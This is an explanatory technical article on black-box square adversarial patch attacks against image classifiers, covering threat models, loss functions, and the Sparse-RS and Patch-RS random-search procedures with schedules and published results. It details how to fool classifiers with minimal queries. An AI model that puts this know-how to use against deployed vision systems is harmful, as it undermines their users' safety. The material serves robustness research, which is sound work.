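# Square adversarial patch attacks: the threat model and how black-box attacks are built for it

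## What may the attacker change and see in a square patch attack?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a number, called a class score, for each class it has learned to tell apart. The class with the highest score is the prediction. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing classifiers, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier for ImageNet returns 1,000 scores per picture.

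An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. In a square patch attack, the attacker may change only the pixels in one block of s by s pixels, but can give them any values. The attacker doesn't try to hide the block. A person would notice it at once but, as long as it is small, would still name the object correctly.

To compare attacks, researchers first fix a threat model. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses the term to mean the combination of the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model, and the set of permitted changes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any class other than the true one. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, such as "toaster" for a photograph of a banana. On ImageNet, 999 classes count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted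 attack, which is why targeted attacks usually get bigger patches and more attempts.

### The patched image

Write the picture as x, an array of numbers between 0 and 1, with three of them (red, green, blue) at every pixel. The attacker chooses two more arrays of the same size. The mask M is 1 inside an s by s square and 0 everywhere else, and δ holds the new colours. The patched image is then

x̃ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ δ

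where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Where M is 0 the original pixel survives, and where M is 1 the pixel comes from δ. So the patch replaces what was there, unlike the faint noise of most adversarial examples, which the attacker adds on top.

*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) and *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) both write the attack in this form. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a defence paper, defines the set of "patched neighbours" as every x̃ that one patch can produce from x. The set includes the untouched picture, since the attacker could paint the original colours back in. An attacker needs only one neighbour that the model gets wrong, so a defender who wants a guarantee has to show that the model gets every neighbour right.

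Limiting δ to values from 0 to 1 made the attack less successful in *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), which tested patches with and without the limit. The patches covered about 2% of the picture and were trained to work on many images, then pasted into the bottom right corner of 100 photographs not used in training. The classifier named the attacker's class in 89% of cases with unlimited values and in 74.1% with valid colours. An attacker who can only upload ordinary image files is restricted to valid colours, so the lower figure applies.

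Papers also differ on where the square may go. Karmon and colleagues put their single-image patches near the corners, where they were least likely to cover the main object. Rao and colleagues use 32 by 32 pixel pictures and don't let the patch overlap the central 10 by 10 region, which rules out 289 of the 625 possible positions for their 8 by 8 patch. Croce and colleagues only require the square to lie fully inside the picture, so their attacker may cover part of the object. This makes the attack easier, though a square that takes up under 1% of the picture can't hide much.

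### Measuring how close the attacker is

An attacker who tries thousands of patches needs to know which of two failures came closer. This is the job of a loss, a number computed from the scores that the attacker tries to push down. For untargeted attacks Croce and colleagues use the margin loss,

L_margin = f_y(x̃) − max over r ≠ y of f_r(x̃)

where f_r is the score of class r and y is the true class. In words, it is the true class's score minus the best score among the others, and it drops below zero exactly when the prediction becomes wrong. For a targeted attack with target class t they use the cross-entropy loss,

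L_CE = −f_t(x̃) + log Σ_r exp(f_r(x̃))

which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to t.

Suppose a classifier knows three classes, the picture shows a cat, and a targeted attacker wants "fox". The scores below are invented.

| Picture | Cat | Dog | Fox | Prediction | Margin loss | Cross-entropy for fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | cat | 1.5 | 3.24 |
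| Patch A | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 | cat | 0.3 | 2.63 |
| Patch B | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | dog | −0.5 | 1.60 |
| Patch C | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | fox | −1.5 | 0.46 |

Patch A doesn't change the predicted class, but it lowers both losses, so the attacker should keep it and build on it. Patch B makes the model predict "dog", which completes an untargeted attack, but a targeted attacker has to continue because "dog" is not the target class. Only patch C succeeds in both attacks.

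No single cross-entropy value separates success from failure. In this example, a loss below 0.69 guarantees success because the fox has more than half of the probability, and a loss above 1.10 rules it out because the fox has less than a third. In between, success depends on how the cat and the dog share the rest. The margin loss does have a fixed threshold, at zero, which makes it convenient for untargeted attacks. Rao and colleagues instead increase the cross-entropy of the true class, and Karmon and colleagues use the target class's score minus the score of the class they want to leave.

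### How large the search is

ImageNet experiments commonly use pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all. A 20 by 20 patch has 400 pixels, 0.8% of the picture. Its top left corner can be in any of 224 − 20 + 1 = 205 rows and as many columns, so it has 205² = 42,025 possible positions. A 40 by 40 patch covers 3.2% of the picture and has 34,225 positions, and a 50 by 50 patch covers 5.0% and has 30,625. Larger patches have fewer positions but many more colour values to set. Each pixel has three colour values, so the attacker chooses 1,200 numbers for a 20 by 20 patch and 7,500 for a 50 by 50 patch.

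An attacker can use gradients to choose the patch's colours but not its position. Changing a colour value from 0.50 to 0.51 shifts the scores a little, and the rate at which they shift is a gradient that the attacker can follow or try to estimate. Image files store only 256 levels per colour, but the steps are fine enough to ignore. If a step takes a value below 0 or above 1, the attacker clips it back into range. The position is a pair of whole numbers, so it has no derivative to follow, and even a one-pixel move changes which pixels of the original picture the patch covers.

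When Karmon and colleagues took a patch made for one picture and one location and shifted it by a single pixel, the network went back to the original class with high confidence. Those patches used out-of-range values, so ordinary colours might behave somewhat differently. Still, the result suggests that the best colours depend heavily on the position, and that an attacker can't simply choose one and then the other. Trying every position isn't realistic either, because one attempt at each of the 42,025 positions would take more than four times a budget of 10,000 attempts and would test only one set of colours.

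### What adjacency costs the attacker

Most work on adversarial examples instead lets the attacker change every pixel by a tiny amount. Rao and colleagues illustrate this with a limit of 0.03 per colour value. On a 224 by 224 picture, the attacker can then alter all 150,528 values slightly. This set of changes is convex, meaning that any blend of two allowed pictures is also allowed. Patches lack this property, since blending two pictures with squares in different places gives a picture with two altered squares.

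Scattered-pixel and frame attacks are more similar to square patch attacks. In a scattered-pixel attack, the attacker may recolor any k pixels anywhere in the image. In a frame attack, the attacker may recolor a thin strip along the border. Croce and colleagues tested all three attacks on the same two ImageNet networks, VGG and ResNet, using a version of random search for each and at most 10,000 model evaluations per image.

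| Permitted change | Pixels | Share of picture | Ways to choose where | Success on VGG | Success on ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scattered pixels | 50 | 0.1% | over 10^170 | 97.6% | 94.6% |
| One 20 by 20 square | 400 | 0.8% | 42,025 | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| Frame 2 pixels wide | 1,776 | 3.5% | 1 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

(The paper's appendix gives the frame 1,176 pixels, but a 2-pixel border on a picture of this size has 1,776.)

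In the first two rows, the square has eight times as many pixels as the scattered pixel attack but does worse by about ten percentage points on VGG and fifteen on ResNet. It also needs more evaluations, averaging 2,160 on VGG against 737 for the scattered pixels. With a square, the attacker loses the freedom to choose the few pixels in the whole picture that most affect the network's output.

However, the success rates may not come from the same set of pictures. Croce and colleagues calculate the scattered-pixel attack's rate only on the pictures, out of 500, that the model originally classified correctly. For the square, they write that they attack 500 pictures but don't say whether they had removed the ones the model already got wrong. This hardly affects the gap on VGG. After the scattered-pixel attack, the model was wrong on 98.2% of all 500 pictures, including those it already got wrong,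 so the gap is around ten points either way.

An attack without gradients can fail because no square patch works on a picture or because the search misses one that does. In the same experiments, the attack of Rao and colleagues, which can read the network's gradients, fooled VGG on 98.3% of pictures with the same 20 by 20 square. A working patch therefore exists for nearly every picture on VGG, and much of the other attack's shortfall there seems to come from not finding it in 10,000 attempts. On ResNet, the attack with gradients succeeded on only 82.2% of pictures, slightly more than the 79.5% for the attack without them. A square of this size may be too restrictive against ResNet, or both attacks may miss patches that exist.

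*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) examines the same trade-off by comparing the random-search square, Patch-RS, with IMPACT, a 2025 attack that builds irregular patches in several pieces, and with its own attack, which draws thin straight strokes. When limited to a nominal 1% of the picture and 10,000 queries, the untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded on 88.2% of pictures with the square, 90.0% with the irregular patches and 92.8% with the strokes. The differences were much larger for targeted attacks. On ViT-B/16, a transformer network, the square reached the target class in 9.2% of cases, the irregular patches in 30.6% and the strokes in 69.6%.

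Shape may not explain all of this, because the three attacks also search and choose colours differently. The areas aren't exactly equal either. The 1% threshold in Gupta and colleagues' attack applies to the average over a batch of pictures, so an individual picture may have more than 1% of its area changed. Still, the direction of the difference agrees with the older result. Keeping the pixels together handicaps the attacker, and the handicap seems to be much larger when the attack must produce one particular wrong answer.

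### What the attacker can see

Chen and colleagues sort patch attacks by what the attacker learns about the model, which affects how hard a given square is to find.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and its weights, so one backward pass gives the gradient for all 1,200 colour values of a 20 by 20 patch. This is the strongest position to attack from, but it is often unrealistic because most companies don't publish the models behind their products.

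A score-based black-box attacker can only submit pictures and read the class scores that come back. Each submission is a query. The attacker can compute both losses from the scores, as in the cat example, but gets one value of the loss per query and no gradient. The attacker has to limit queries because they take time and often money, and Chen and colleagues add that a long series of nearly identical pictures may set off a fraud detector. Croce and colleagues allow 10,000 queries for an untargeted patch and 50,000 for a targeted one. Those budgets suit a researcher with a copy of the model better than someone attacking a paid service.

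In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the predicted class, not the scores. In the cat example, patch A would look like a complete failure because the prediction is "cat" both before and after the patch is applied. The attacker can't see the margin fall from 1.5 to 0.3, which would have encouraged a score-based attacker.

Some attackers make the patch without querying the target. They use white-box methods on a surrogate, a model of their own that they hope resembles the victim's, and then try the patch on the real target. This requires suitable training data or ready-made similar networks, and Chen and colleagues point out that the patch is not guaranteed to work on the target. Croce and colleagues exclude surrogates from their threat model, so their attacker has to learn everything from the scores.

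### One picture or many

The formula for x̃ doesn't specify whether the attacker may make a new patch for each picture. With an image-specific patch, the attacker chooses both M and δ for one picture. With a universal patch, the attacker fixes δ once and expects it to work on pictures that weren't used to make it, often at random positions.

Universal patches are the more alarming kind, since one person can make the patch and anyone can use it. They are also harder to make. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, search for the patch p that maximises an average,

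p̂ = arg max over p of E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here ŷ is the target class, and A pastes the patch into picture x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. The average E runs over random pictures, locations and transformations. A patch that relies on a peculiarity of one photograph scores badly on this average, so the search favours patches that work almost anywhere. But according to Karmon and colleagues, the patches in that work had to be large, covering about 10% of the picture to succeed in about 90% of conditions, even with white-box access.

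An image-specific patch has to work on only one picture, and Rao and colleagues test this kind of patch because it is the stronger attack. But the attacker must have the exact picture in advance, be able to run all the queries on it, and then get the altered version to the model with every pixel in place.

### How the square came to be the standard

The first work in this line, Fawzi and Frossard's *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (2016), tested how well classifiers cope with occlusion, among other everyday disturbances. They covered photographs of faces with three black rectangles and looked for placements that made a face recogniser name the wrong person. The search was a random walk of 1,000 steps using a standard sampling method, the Metropolis algorithm. Each step proposes a small change to the rectangles and always accepts it if it makes a wrong answer more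 likely, after a penalty for covering more of the picture. Otherwise, it accepts the change only some of the time. A small box over the nose was often enough to cause an error. The search used only the class probabilities, so today it would be called a score-based black-box attack with movable patches. The rectangles stayed black, and Fawzi and Frossard did not try to optimise their colour.

Brown and colleagues did roughly the reverse a year later, optimising the colours and choosing the position at random. When they printed the patch as a sticker and placed it on a table next to a banana, VGG16's classification changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. Karmon and colleagues then tested how small a purely digital patch could be. They reduced it to a square of 42 by 42 pixels on a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the area, but still picked its location beforehand.

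In 2020, Rao and colleagues again let the attacker choose the square's position. Their attack alternates between a gradient step on the colours and a trial move of the whole square by a few pixels up, down, left or right, and keeps the move if it raises the model's loss on the true class. Croce and colleagues kept this image-specific, movable square but removed the attacker's access to gradients, and most of the black-box comparisons use this setting. Defence work by Zhou and colleagues in 2026 still models a patch as one contiguous square region.

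### What the digital model leaves out

All of this assumes that the attacker can write values directly into the array that the network reads. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) points out that an attacker who prints a pattern and lets a camera capture it doesn't need such access. But according to *AdvScene* (2026), a physical patch has to survive printing, the camera, changes of viewpoint, distance and light, and sensor noise. The formula for x̃ doesn't include any of these effects.

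A printed patch's angle and how much of the view it fills affect how well it works. Brown and colleagues advise keeping their printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright, and on a phone app they had not designed it for, it worked only if it filled a large part of the view. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a test of 30 patches against an object detector, which locates things in a picture as well as naming them, under varied light, distance (3, 6 and 9 metres) and angle. The printed patch could still fool an undefended detector. With defences switched on, the detector's precision was 30 to 50% lower at angles between −30 and 30 degrees than at other angles, so a success rate for a printed patch would mean little without the angle.

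An image-specific patch that fails after a shift of one pixel would have almost no chance under such conditions, so success rates from the digital setting are weak evidence of how well stickers on road signs would work. Guarantees from the digital setting apply more readily to physical stickers. If a photographed sticker fits inside the permitted square and casts no shadow beyond it, the result is a possible δ, however the printer and the light changed its colours, and a proof that holds for every δ covers it.

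## How does random search find a patch's colours and position?

With only one loss value per query, a score-based attacker gets no hint about which colour to change or where to move the square. Random search doesn't need one. The attacker keeps one current picture, makes a random change to it and spends a query on the result. If the loss fell, the changed picture becomes the current one. If it didn't, the attacker discards the change and tries another. With z for the current picture, u for the random change and L for the loss, the rule is

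z_next = z + u if L(z + u) < L(z), and z_next = z otherwise.

Rastrigin introduced random search in 1963. Each proposal starts from the best patch found so far, so small improvements add up. The name is slightly misleading, because it can suggest that the attacker draws a new patch each time.

The rule suits patches because the attacker only has to generate valid candidates. Moving a square 30 pixels to the left or changing a pixel from red to blue produces another valid patch. The attacker tests both kinds of change in the same way, by submitting the result and comparing two numbers. This works even though the position has no gradient, and the attacker doesn't have to list the possible arrangements. The number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of patches, according to *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information* (2024). One 20 by 20 square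 has 42,025 possible positions, while two have roughly 880 million possible pairs of positions.

The drawback is that the attacker learns from each query only whether one proposal beat the current picture, and makes no further use of the proposals that failed. This is why Croce and colleagues call the choice of what to propose the key ingredient of the method.

Random search is also greedy, meaning it never accepts a worse picture. It can therefore get stuck on a patch that no single proposal improves, even when a completely different patch would work. Fawzi and Frossard's random walk with black rectangles sometimes accepted a worse placement, which can help a search get unstuck.

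### Square Attack

Patch-RS takes most of its proposals from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which has a different threat model. In that model, the attacker can change every pixel of the picture, but each colour value by at most a small amount ε, such as 0.05.

Their attack starts by laying vertical stripes over the whole picture, each one pixel wide. In each stripe, it randomly raises or lowers red, green and blue by the full ε. Convolutional networks are very sensitive to such stripes. On VGG, the median number of queries was 1, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures.

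If the stripes aren't enough, the attack moves on to random search. For each proposal, it picks a random square of the picture and, for each colour channel, sets the change throughout that square to either +ε or −ε. It uses only these two extremes because successful changes of this kind are usually at the limit. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the square shape by looking at the first layer of a convolutional network, which slides a small filter over the picture. The attacker can shift the filter's output most where every pixel under the filter has changed. So, for a given number of changed pixels, the attacker wants the changed region to contain as many complete filter positions as possible. With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle 14, a 3 by 12 rectangle 10, and a 2 by 18 strip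 none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the shape closest to one, always contains the most.

The count covers only the first layer, so it can't show that squares save queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested that by running variants of the attack on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 pictures. Every variant in the table eventually fooled the network on practically all the pictures, but some needed many more queries than others.

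| Shape of each change | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |
| Square | one per channel | random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per pixel and channel | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Scattered pixels | one per channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Scattered pixels | one per pixel and channel | stripes | 401 | 48 |

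Keeping the changed pixels together made the largest difference, cutting the average number of queries from 339 to 73. Using one colour change for the whole square, rather than a separate sign for each pixel, also roughly halved the average. Patch-RS keeps both choices.

### The Sparse-RS loop

Croce and colleagues noticed that random search could handle attacks on a few pixels just as well, as long as the attacker also searches over which pixels to change. Their framework, Sparse-RS, tracks the changed pixels' positions and values. For a square patch, the loop runs as follows.

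1. Choose a starting position and starting colours, paste the patch into the picture, and query the model for the loss.
2. Propose either new colours or a new position.
3. Paste the proposed patch into a clean copy of the original picture and query again.
4. If the loss is lower, keep the proposal. Otherwise go back to the previous patch.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

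Step 3 uses a clean copy, so when the patch moves, the pixels it uncovers return to their original values and every candidate contains exactly one square.

In its general form, Sparse-RS can change positions and values in the same step. For patches, each query tests a change to only one of them, so a bad move can't spoil a good colour change, or the reverse.

All versions of Sparse-RS use the full perturbation budget from the first query. For a patch, the search always repaints the whole square, although the attacker could leave some pixels unchanged or alter them only slightly, because larger changes are expected to cause a misclassification sooner. The proposed changes also start large and shrink during the search, much as gradient methods take smaller steps near a solution.

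In targeted attacks, no fixed value of the cross-entropy loss marks success, so the loss alone can't serve as the stopping test. The code that Croce and colleagues released also compares the target class's score with the highest score among the other classes. It accepts any proposal that gives the target the highest score, even if the cross-entropy didn't fall.

### The starting patch and its colours

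Patch-RS is Sparse-RS with proposals designed for square patches. To make the first patch, it takes a black square and draws 1,000 smaller squares on it at random positions. Each has a random size and one of eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. These are the colours whose RGB channels are each either 0 or 1. In the code of Croce and colleagues, the small squares have sides of 1 to 4 pixels when the patch is 20 by 20. The 1,000 squares then cover each pixel about 19 times on average, so almost none of the black background remains. The code puts the finished patch at a random position in the picture.

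A colour proposal picks a random square inside the patch and fills it with one of the eight colours. At iteration i, for a patch of side s, the filled square has side

s⁽ⁱ⁾ = √α⁽ⁱ⁾ · s

so α is the share of the patch's area that one proposal repaints. It starts at 0.4 for untargeted attacks and 0.1 for targeted ones. With a budget of 10,000 queries, it halves after 10, 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. For other budgets, the halving points scale in proportion.

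Every pixel in the patch is always one of the eight colours. For a 20 by 20 patch, this cuts the number of possible colourings from about 10^2890, with 256 levels per channel, to about 10^361. That is still too many to try, but each proposal now makes a large change. The restriction may rule out a few patches that need intermediate shades. Croce and colleagues don't test a version of Patch-RS that allows these shades, so their experiments don't show how much the restriction weakens the attack.

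The table shows the schedule for a 20 by 20 patch on a 224 by 224 picture, with 10,000 queries and α starting at 0.4. The last column gives the largest permitted move in each direction at the end of each phase.

| Proposals | √α · 20 | Side used in the code | Share of patch repainted | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 12.6 | 12 | 36% | 167 |
| 11–50 | 8.9 | 8 | 16% | 167 |
| 51–200 | 6.3 | 6 | 9% | 164 |
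| 201–500 | 4.5 | 4 | 4% | 159 |
| 501–1,000 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.25% | 151 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 2.2 | 2 | 1% | 134 |
| 2,001–5,999 | 1.6, then 1.1 | 1 | 0.25% | 67 |
| 6,000–9,999 | 1.1, falling to 0.6 | 1 (one channel only) | 0.25% | 0 |

The code of Croce and colleagues rounds side lengths down to whole numbers. Andriushchenko and colleagues state a different rule for Square Attack, which is to round to the nearest whole number. That rule would give sides of 13 and 9 at the start, which makes little difference, but it would have a larger effect later. A side of 1.6 would round up to 2, so the 2 by 2 squares would last until proposal 4,000 and the single-channel changes would begin at proposal 7,000.

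From proposal 6,000, each Patch-RS colour proposal flips one channel of one pixel between 0 and 1. A magenta pixel, for example, might lose its red and become blue. Earlier one-pixel proposals could change a pixel to any of the seven other colours, giving 2,800 possible changes in a 20 by 20 patch, of which only 1,200 alter a single channel. The last phase contains about 3,200 colour proposals, enough to try each of those 1,200 flips two to three times on average. If the patch stayed the same throughout, the search would miss only about 7% of them. A failed attack therefore tends to end on a patch that almost no single flip could improve.

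Most successful attacks end before the long run of tiny changes, which only helps with the harder pictures. Croce and colleagues report a median of around 430 queries for the untargeted attack on both VGG and ResNet, at which point the proposals still repaint 4 by 4 squares.

A targeted attack uses a 40 by 40 patch, 50,000 queries and a starting α of 0.1. Since 40√0.1 equals 20√0.4, the proposals have the same side lengths in pixels as before. But each phase lasts five times as long, and because the patch has four times the area, the first proposals repaint 9% of it instead of 36%.

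### Moving the square

Patch-RS makes four colour proposals for each proposed move in an untargeted attack, and nine in a targeted attack. Croce and colleagues explain that a targeted attacker has more queries and a larger patch to colour, but slightly fewer possible positions, so a larger share of the queries should go to colours.

To move the square, Patch-RS draws one random shift for the rows and another for the columns, both between −h and h. The limit h falls linearly from 0.75 of the picture's side to zero. On a 224 by 224 picture, h starts at 168 pixels, reaches 84 after 5,000 queries, and drops below one pixel about 60 queries before the end. The search clips any shift that would take the square out of the picture, so that the square stops at the edge.

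From the middle of the picture, about 63% of early proposals overshoot at least one edge and are clipped back to it, so the search tests positions along the border much more often than a uniform draw would. When the square is already in a corner, about a quarter of early moves would take it further out in both directions. Clipping then leaves it where it was, which wastes the query.

The schedule for colour changes also shrinks much faster than the one for moves. By proposal 2,000, colour changes are about to shrink to single pixels, but a move can still reach 134 pixels. At that range, only about one proposed move in 2,900 lands within two pixels of the current position both horizontally and vertically. An attacker who has found nearly the right position is therefore unlikely to adjust it by a pixel or two until late in the search, when the range is narrow.

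The evidence for shrinking the proposals comes from the scattered-pixel version of Sparse-RS, where Croce and colleagues compared the shrinking schedule with constant sizes on VGG. Small constant changes still reached a high success rate but increased the median number of queries, while large ones ended with clearly lower success rates. This matches the intuition that large steps find a promising region and small ones refine the attack within it. Croce and colleagues don't report the same test for patches, where two schedules run at the same time and the best speed for one may depend on the other.

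### A few proposals, followed through

Suppose an untargeted attacker has a 20 by 20 patch and uses the margin loss, so the attack succeeds once the loss is negative. The losses below are invented, but the sizes and the order of proposals follow the paper's schedule.

| Query | Proposal | Its loss | Decision | Loss kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting mosaic at row 40, column 150 | 5.2 | start | 5.2 |
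| 2 | Red 12 by 12 square in the patch | 5.6 | reject | 5.2 |
| 3 | Yellow 12 by 12 square | 4.7 | accept | 4.7 |
| 4 | Black 12 by 12 square | 4.9 | reject | 4.7 |
| 5 | White 12 by 12 square | 4.4 | accept | 4.4 |
| 6 | Move 61 rows down, 88 columns left | 3.1 | accept | 3.1 |
| … | | | | |
| 2,900 | One pixel from green to cyan | 0.04 | accept | 0.04 |
| 2,901 | Move 15 rows up, 40 columns right | 2.6 | reject | 0.04 |
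| 2,902 | One pixel from black to magenta | −0.02 | accept | −0.02 |

The black square at query 4 gives a loss of 4.9, which improves on the starting mosaic's 5.2. The attacker still rejects it because it doesn't improve on the current patch, which includes the yellow square. At query 5, the attacker adds the white square to the current patch, covering part of the yellow square.

At query 6, the patch keeps its colours and moves to row 101, column 62. A large gain from a move is plausible this early because the colours are still crude and haven't adapted to one place. By query 2,901, they have had thousands of proposals to adapt. A one-pixel shift was enough to stop a patch by Karmon and colleagues from working, so a 40-column move will probably make this patch less effective. The new place might be better with the right colours, but to find out, the attacker would have to keep a worse picture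 for a while, which the acceptance rule forbids.

At query 2,902, changing one pixel brings the loss below zero. The model now predicts a wrong class, so the attack stops with more than 7,000 queries unused.

### Where the released code departs from the paper

The paper by Croce and colleagues describes moving the patch on every fifth iteration of the untargeted attack. Their released code defaults to every fourth, which gives three colour proposals per move instead of four. The evaluation script accepts a command-line option for this number but never passes it to the attack, so anyone who runs the published command gets a slightly different search from the one in the paper. The effect is probably small, because one and four colour proposals per move gave similar results in the paper's tests.

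The paper doesn't say whether the success rates for patches include pictures that the model already got wrong, but the script by Croce and colleagues suggests they don't. Its untargeted attack runs only on pictures that the model first classifies correctly, and the success rate is the share of those pictures on which the attack fools the model. If the published figures came from this script, the patch success rates are calculated on the same basis as those for scattered pixels.

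### Other ways to choose the colours

The position updates don't depend on how the attacker chooses the colours. Croce and colleagues point out that a patch's colours only have to stay between 0 and 1, so any black-box attack designed to make small changes to a whole picture can supply them. The attacker applies it to the patch alone and raises ε, the limit on how much each colour value can change, to 1. The limit then has no effect, because values between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1.

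They try this with Square Attack and with SignHunter, an attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly. With Square Attack, the patch starts as vertical stripes, and every later proposal recolours a square in all three channels. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe SignHunter as dividing the picture into a coarse grid, testing block by block whether a change of +ε or −ε is better, then refining the grid and repeating. Its inventors present this as a way to estimate the signs of the gradient, which give the direction to change each colour value but not the amount.

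With the same position updates, an untargeted 20 by 20 patch fooled VGG on 82.6% of pictures with SignHunter, 85.6% with Square Attack and 87.8% with Patch-RS. On ResNet, the figures were 75.3%, 78.5% and 79.5%. Croce and colleagues don't report variation between runs for the SignHunter version because, they say, SignHunter is deterministic. But the position updates in that version are still random, so another run could give a somewhat different result.

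### How much the special ingredients add

Patch-RS differs from the Square Attack version in that it starts from a mosaic and makes single-channel changes. Croce and colleagues tested each difference separately and ran every version with five random seeds. A seed fixes the attack's random choices, so different seeds give different runs. The number after ± is the standard deviation over the seeds.

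| Start | Single-channel changes | Success on VGG | Success on ResNet | Median queries, VGG | Median queries, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | no | 85.6% ± 1.1 | 78.5% ± 1.0 | 533 | 458 |
| Stripes | yes | 85.7% ± 1.4 | 79.1% ± 1.1 | 533 | 458 |
| Squares | no | 87.1% ± 0.9 | 78.9% ± 1.3 | 429 | 438 |
| Squares | yes | 87.8% ± 0.7 | 79.5% ± 1.4 | 429 | 438 |

Together, the two ingredients add 2.2 percentage points on VGG and 1.0 on ResNet. The ResNet gain is no larger than the usual difference between runs, so it could be luck. The VGG gain is about two to three times the standard deviation. With five seeds on each side, it is probably real but small, at most 11 pictures out of 500.

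Most of the VGG gain comes from the mosaic, which also cuts the median number of queries on VGG from 533 to 429. The medians varied by only 20 to 40 queries between seeds. On ResNet, the median hardly changes. The vertical stripes that worked so well in Square Attack seem to lose their advantage inside a small patch with extreme colours, at least on VGG.

The evidence for single-channel changes is weaker. They help in all four comparisons, but only by 0.1 to 0.7 points, which is always less than one standard deviation. The standard deviations may make the evidence look weaker than it is. Versions with and without these changes follow the same procedure for the first 6,000 proposals, so runs with the same seed should share most of their random variation. Comparing them seed by seed would be a better test, but the paper gives only averages.

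### What the mathematics guarantees

Croce and colleagues prove a bound on the number of queries that random search needs, but the proof is for scattered pixels and a linear model. In the proof, the image is a list of d features, each 0 or 1, and the attacker may change k of them. Because the model is linear, each change adds a fixed amount to the loss, whatever the other features are. The attacker's goal is to find any k of the m most useful features.

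The search swaps one chosen feature for an unchosen one and keeps the swap if the loss falls. Suppose i of the k chosen features are already among the best m. To make progress, the attacker has to drop one of the k − i poor choices and pick up one of the m − i good features still available. The probability of this is

P = (k − i)/k · (m − i)/(d − k)

The average wait for the next good feature is 1/P queries. Adding up the waits from i = 0 to i = k − 1 gives the expected total,

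E[t] = (d − k) · k · Σ 1/((k − i)(m − i)) < (d − k) · k · (ln k + 2)/(m − k)

Measuring the effect of each feature separately would take about d queries, which is 150,528 for an ImageNet picture. Changing 50 pixels means k = 150. If the attacker accepts any of the best 10,000 features, the bound is about 16,000 queries, roughly a tenth of the number needed to measure every feature. If the attacker accepts only the best 1,000, the bound rises to about 186,000 and no longer guarantees a saving. In this model, random search needs few queries only when many different choices are good enough.

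The argument doesn't carry over to square patches. A patch attacker can't swap one pixel for another, because moving the square changes a whole block of positions at once. Real networks aren't linear either. Croce and colleagues note that most modern networks are linear in small regions, so their result should roughly hold for pictures close to the original. But repainting a block of pixels in extreme colours takes the picture far from the original.

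Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, if the loss is smooth and the picture has no limits on its values, a variant of Square Attack with suitable step sizes eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. The model may still classify the picture correctly at that point. The proof also requires a separate random sign for every pixel and channel in the square. In their experiment, this variant needed 153 queries on average, against 73 for the actual attack, which doesn't satisfy the proof's assumptions. The case for Patch-RS therefore rests on experiments.

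### Square-shaped proposals with many candidates

Random search follows a single picture, so one could ask whether a group of candidates that share information would do better. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, tested this for small changes to whole pictures. (They use "closed-box" for black-box.)

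Consensus-based optimisation keeps a set of candidates z₁ to z_N and calculates a weighted average of them,

c = Σ zₙ exp(−β L(zₙ)) / Σ exp(−β L(zₙ))

where β controls how strongly the average favours candidates with a low loss. Each candidate then moves towards c and receives some random noise. In the standard version, the noise is larger for candidates further from c, so the group explores widely while its members disagree and settles down as they converge.

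Roith and colleagues first described each attack by the sizes and positions of 50 squares and used the method to adjust those numbers. The attack failed on 20.9% of pictures for Inception v3, 9.5% for ResNet-50 and 4.5% for VGG. They then used whole pictures as the candidates and replaced the usual noise with random squares, as in Square Attack. The failure rate fell to 1.2% for Inception v3 and to zero for the other two networks.

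| Attack | Failures on Inception | Average queries, Inception | Average queries, ResNet | Average queries, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus-based, 50 adjustable squares | 20.9% | 380 | 293 | 182 |
| Consensus-based, square noise | 1.2% | 227 | 96 | 40 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 73 | 31 |

The averages count only successful attacks, which makes the first row look better than it should, because that attack failed on many pictures. Even with square noise, the group of candidates still did worse than plain random search. The Square Attack figures match those that Andriushchenko and colleagues published, so the two attacks probably weren't tested on the same pictures, and small differences may not mean much. The improvement from square noise is too large for a difference in pictures to explain. For this threat model, the shape of the proposals seems to matter more than whether the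 attacker follows one candidate or ten.

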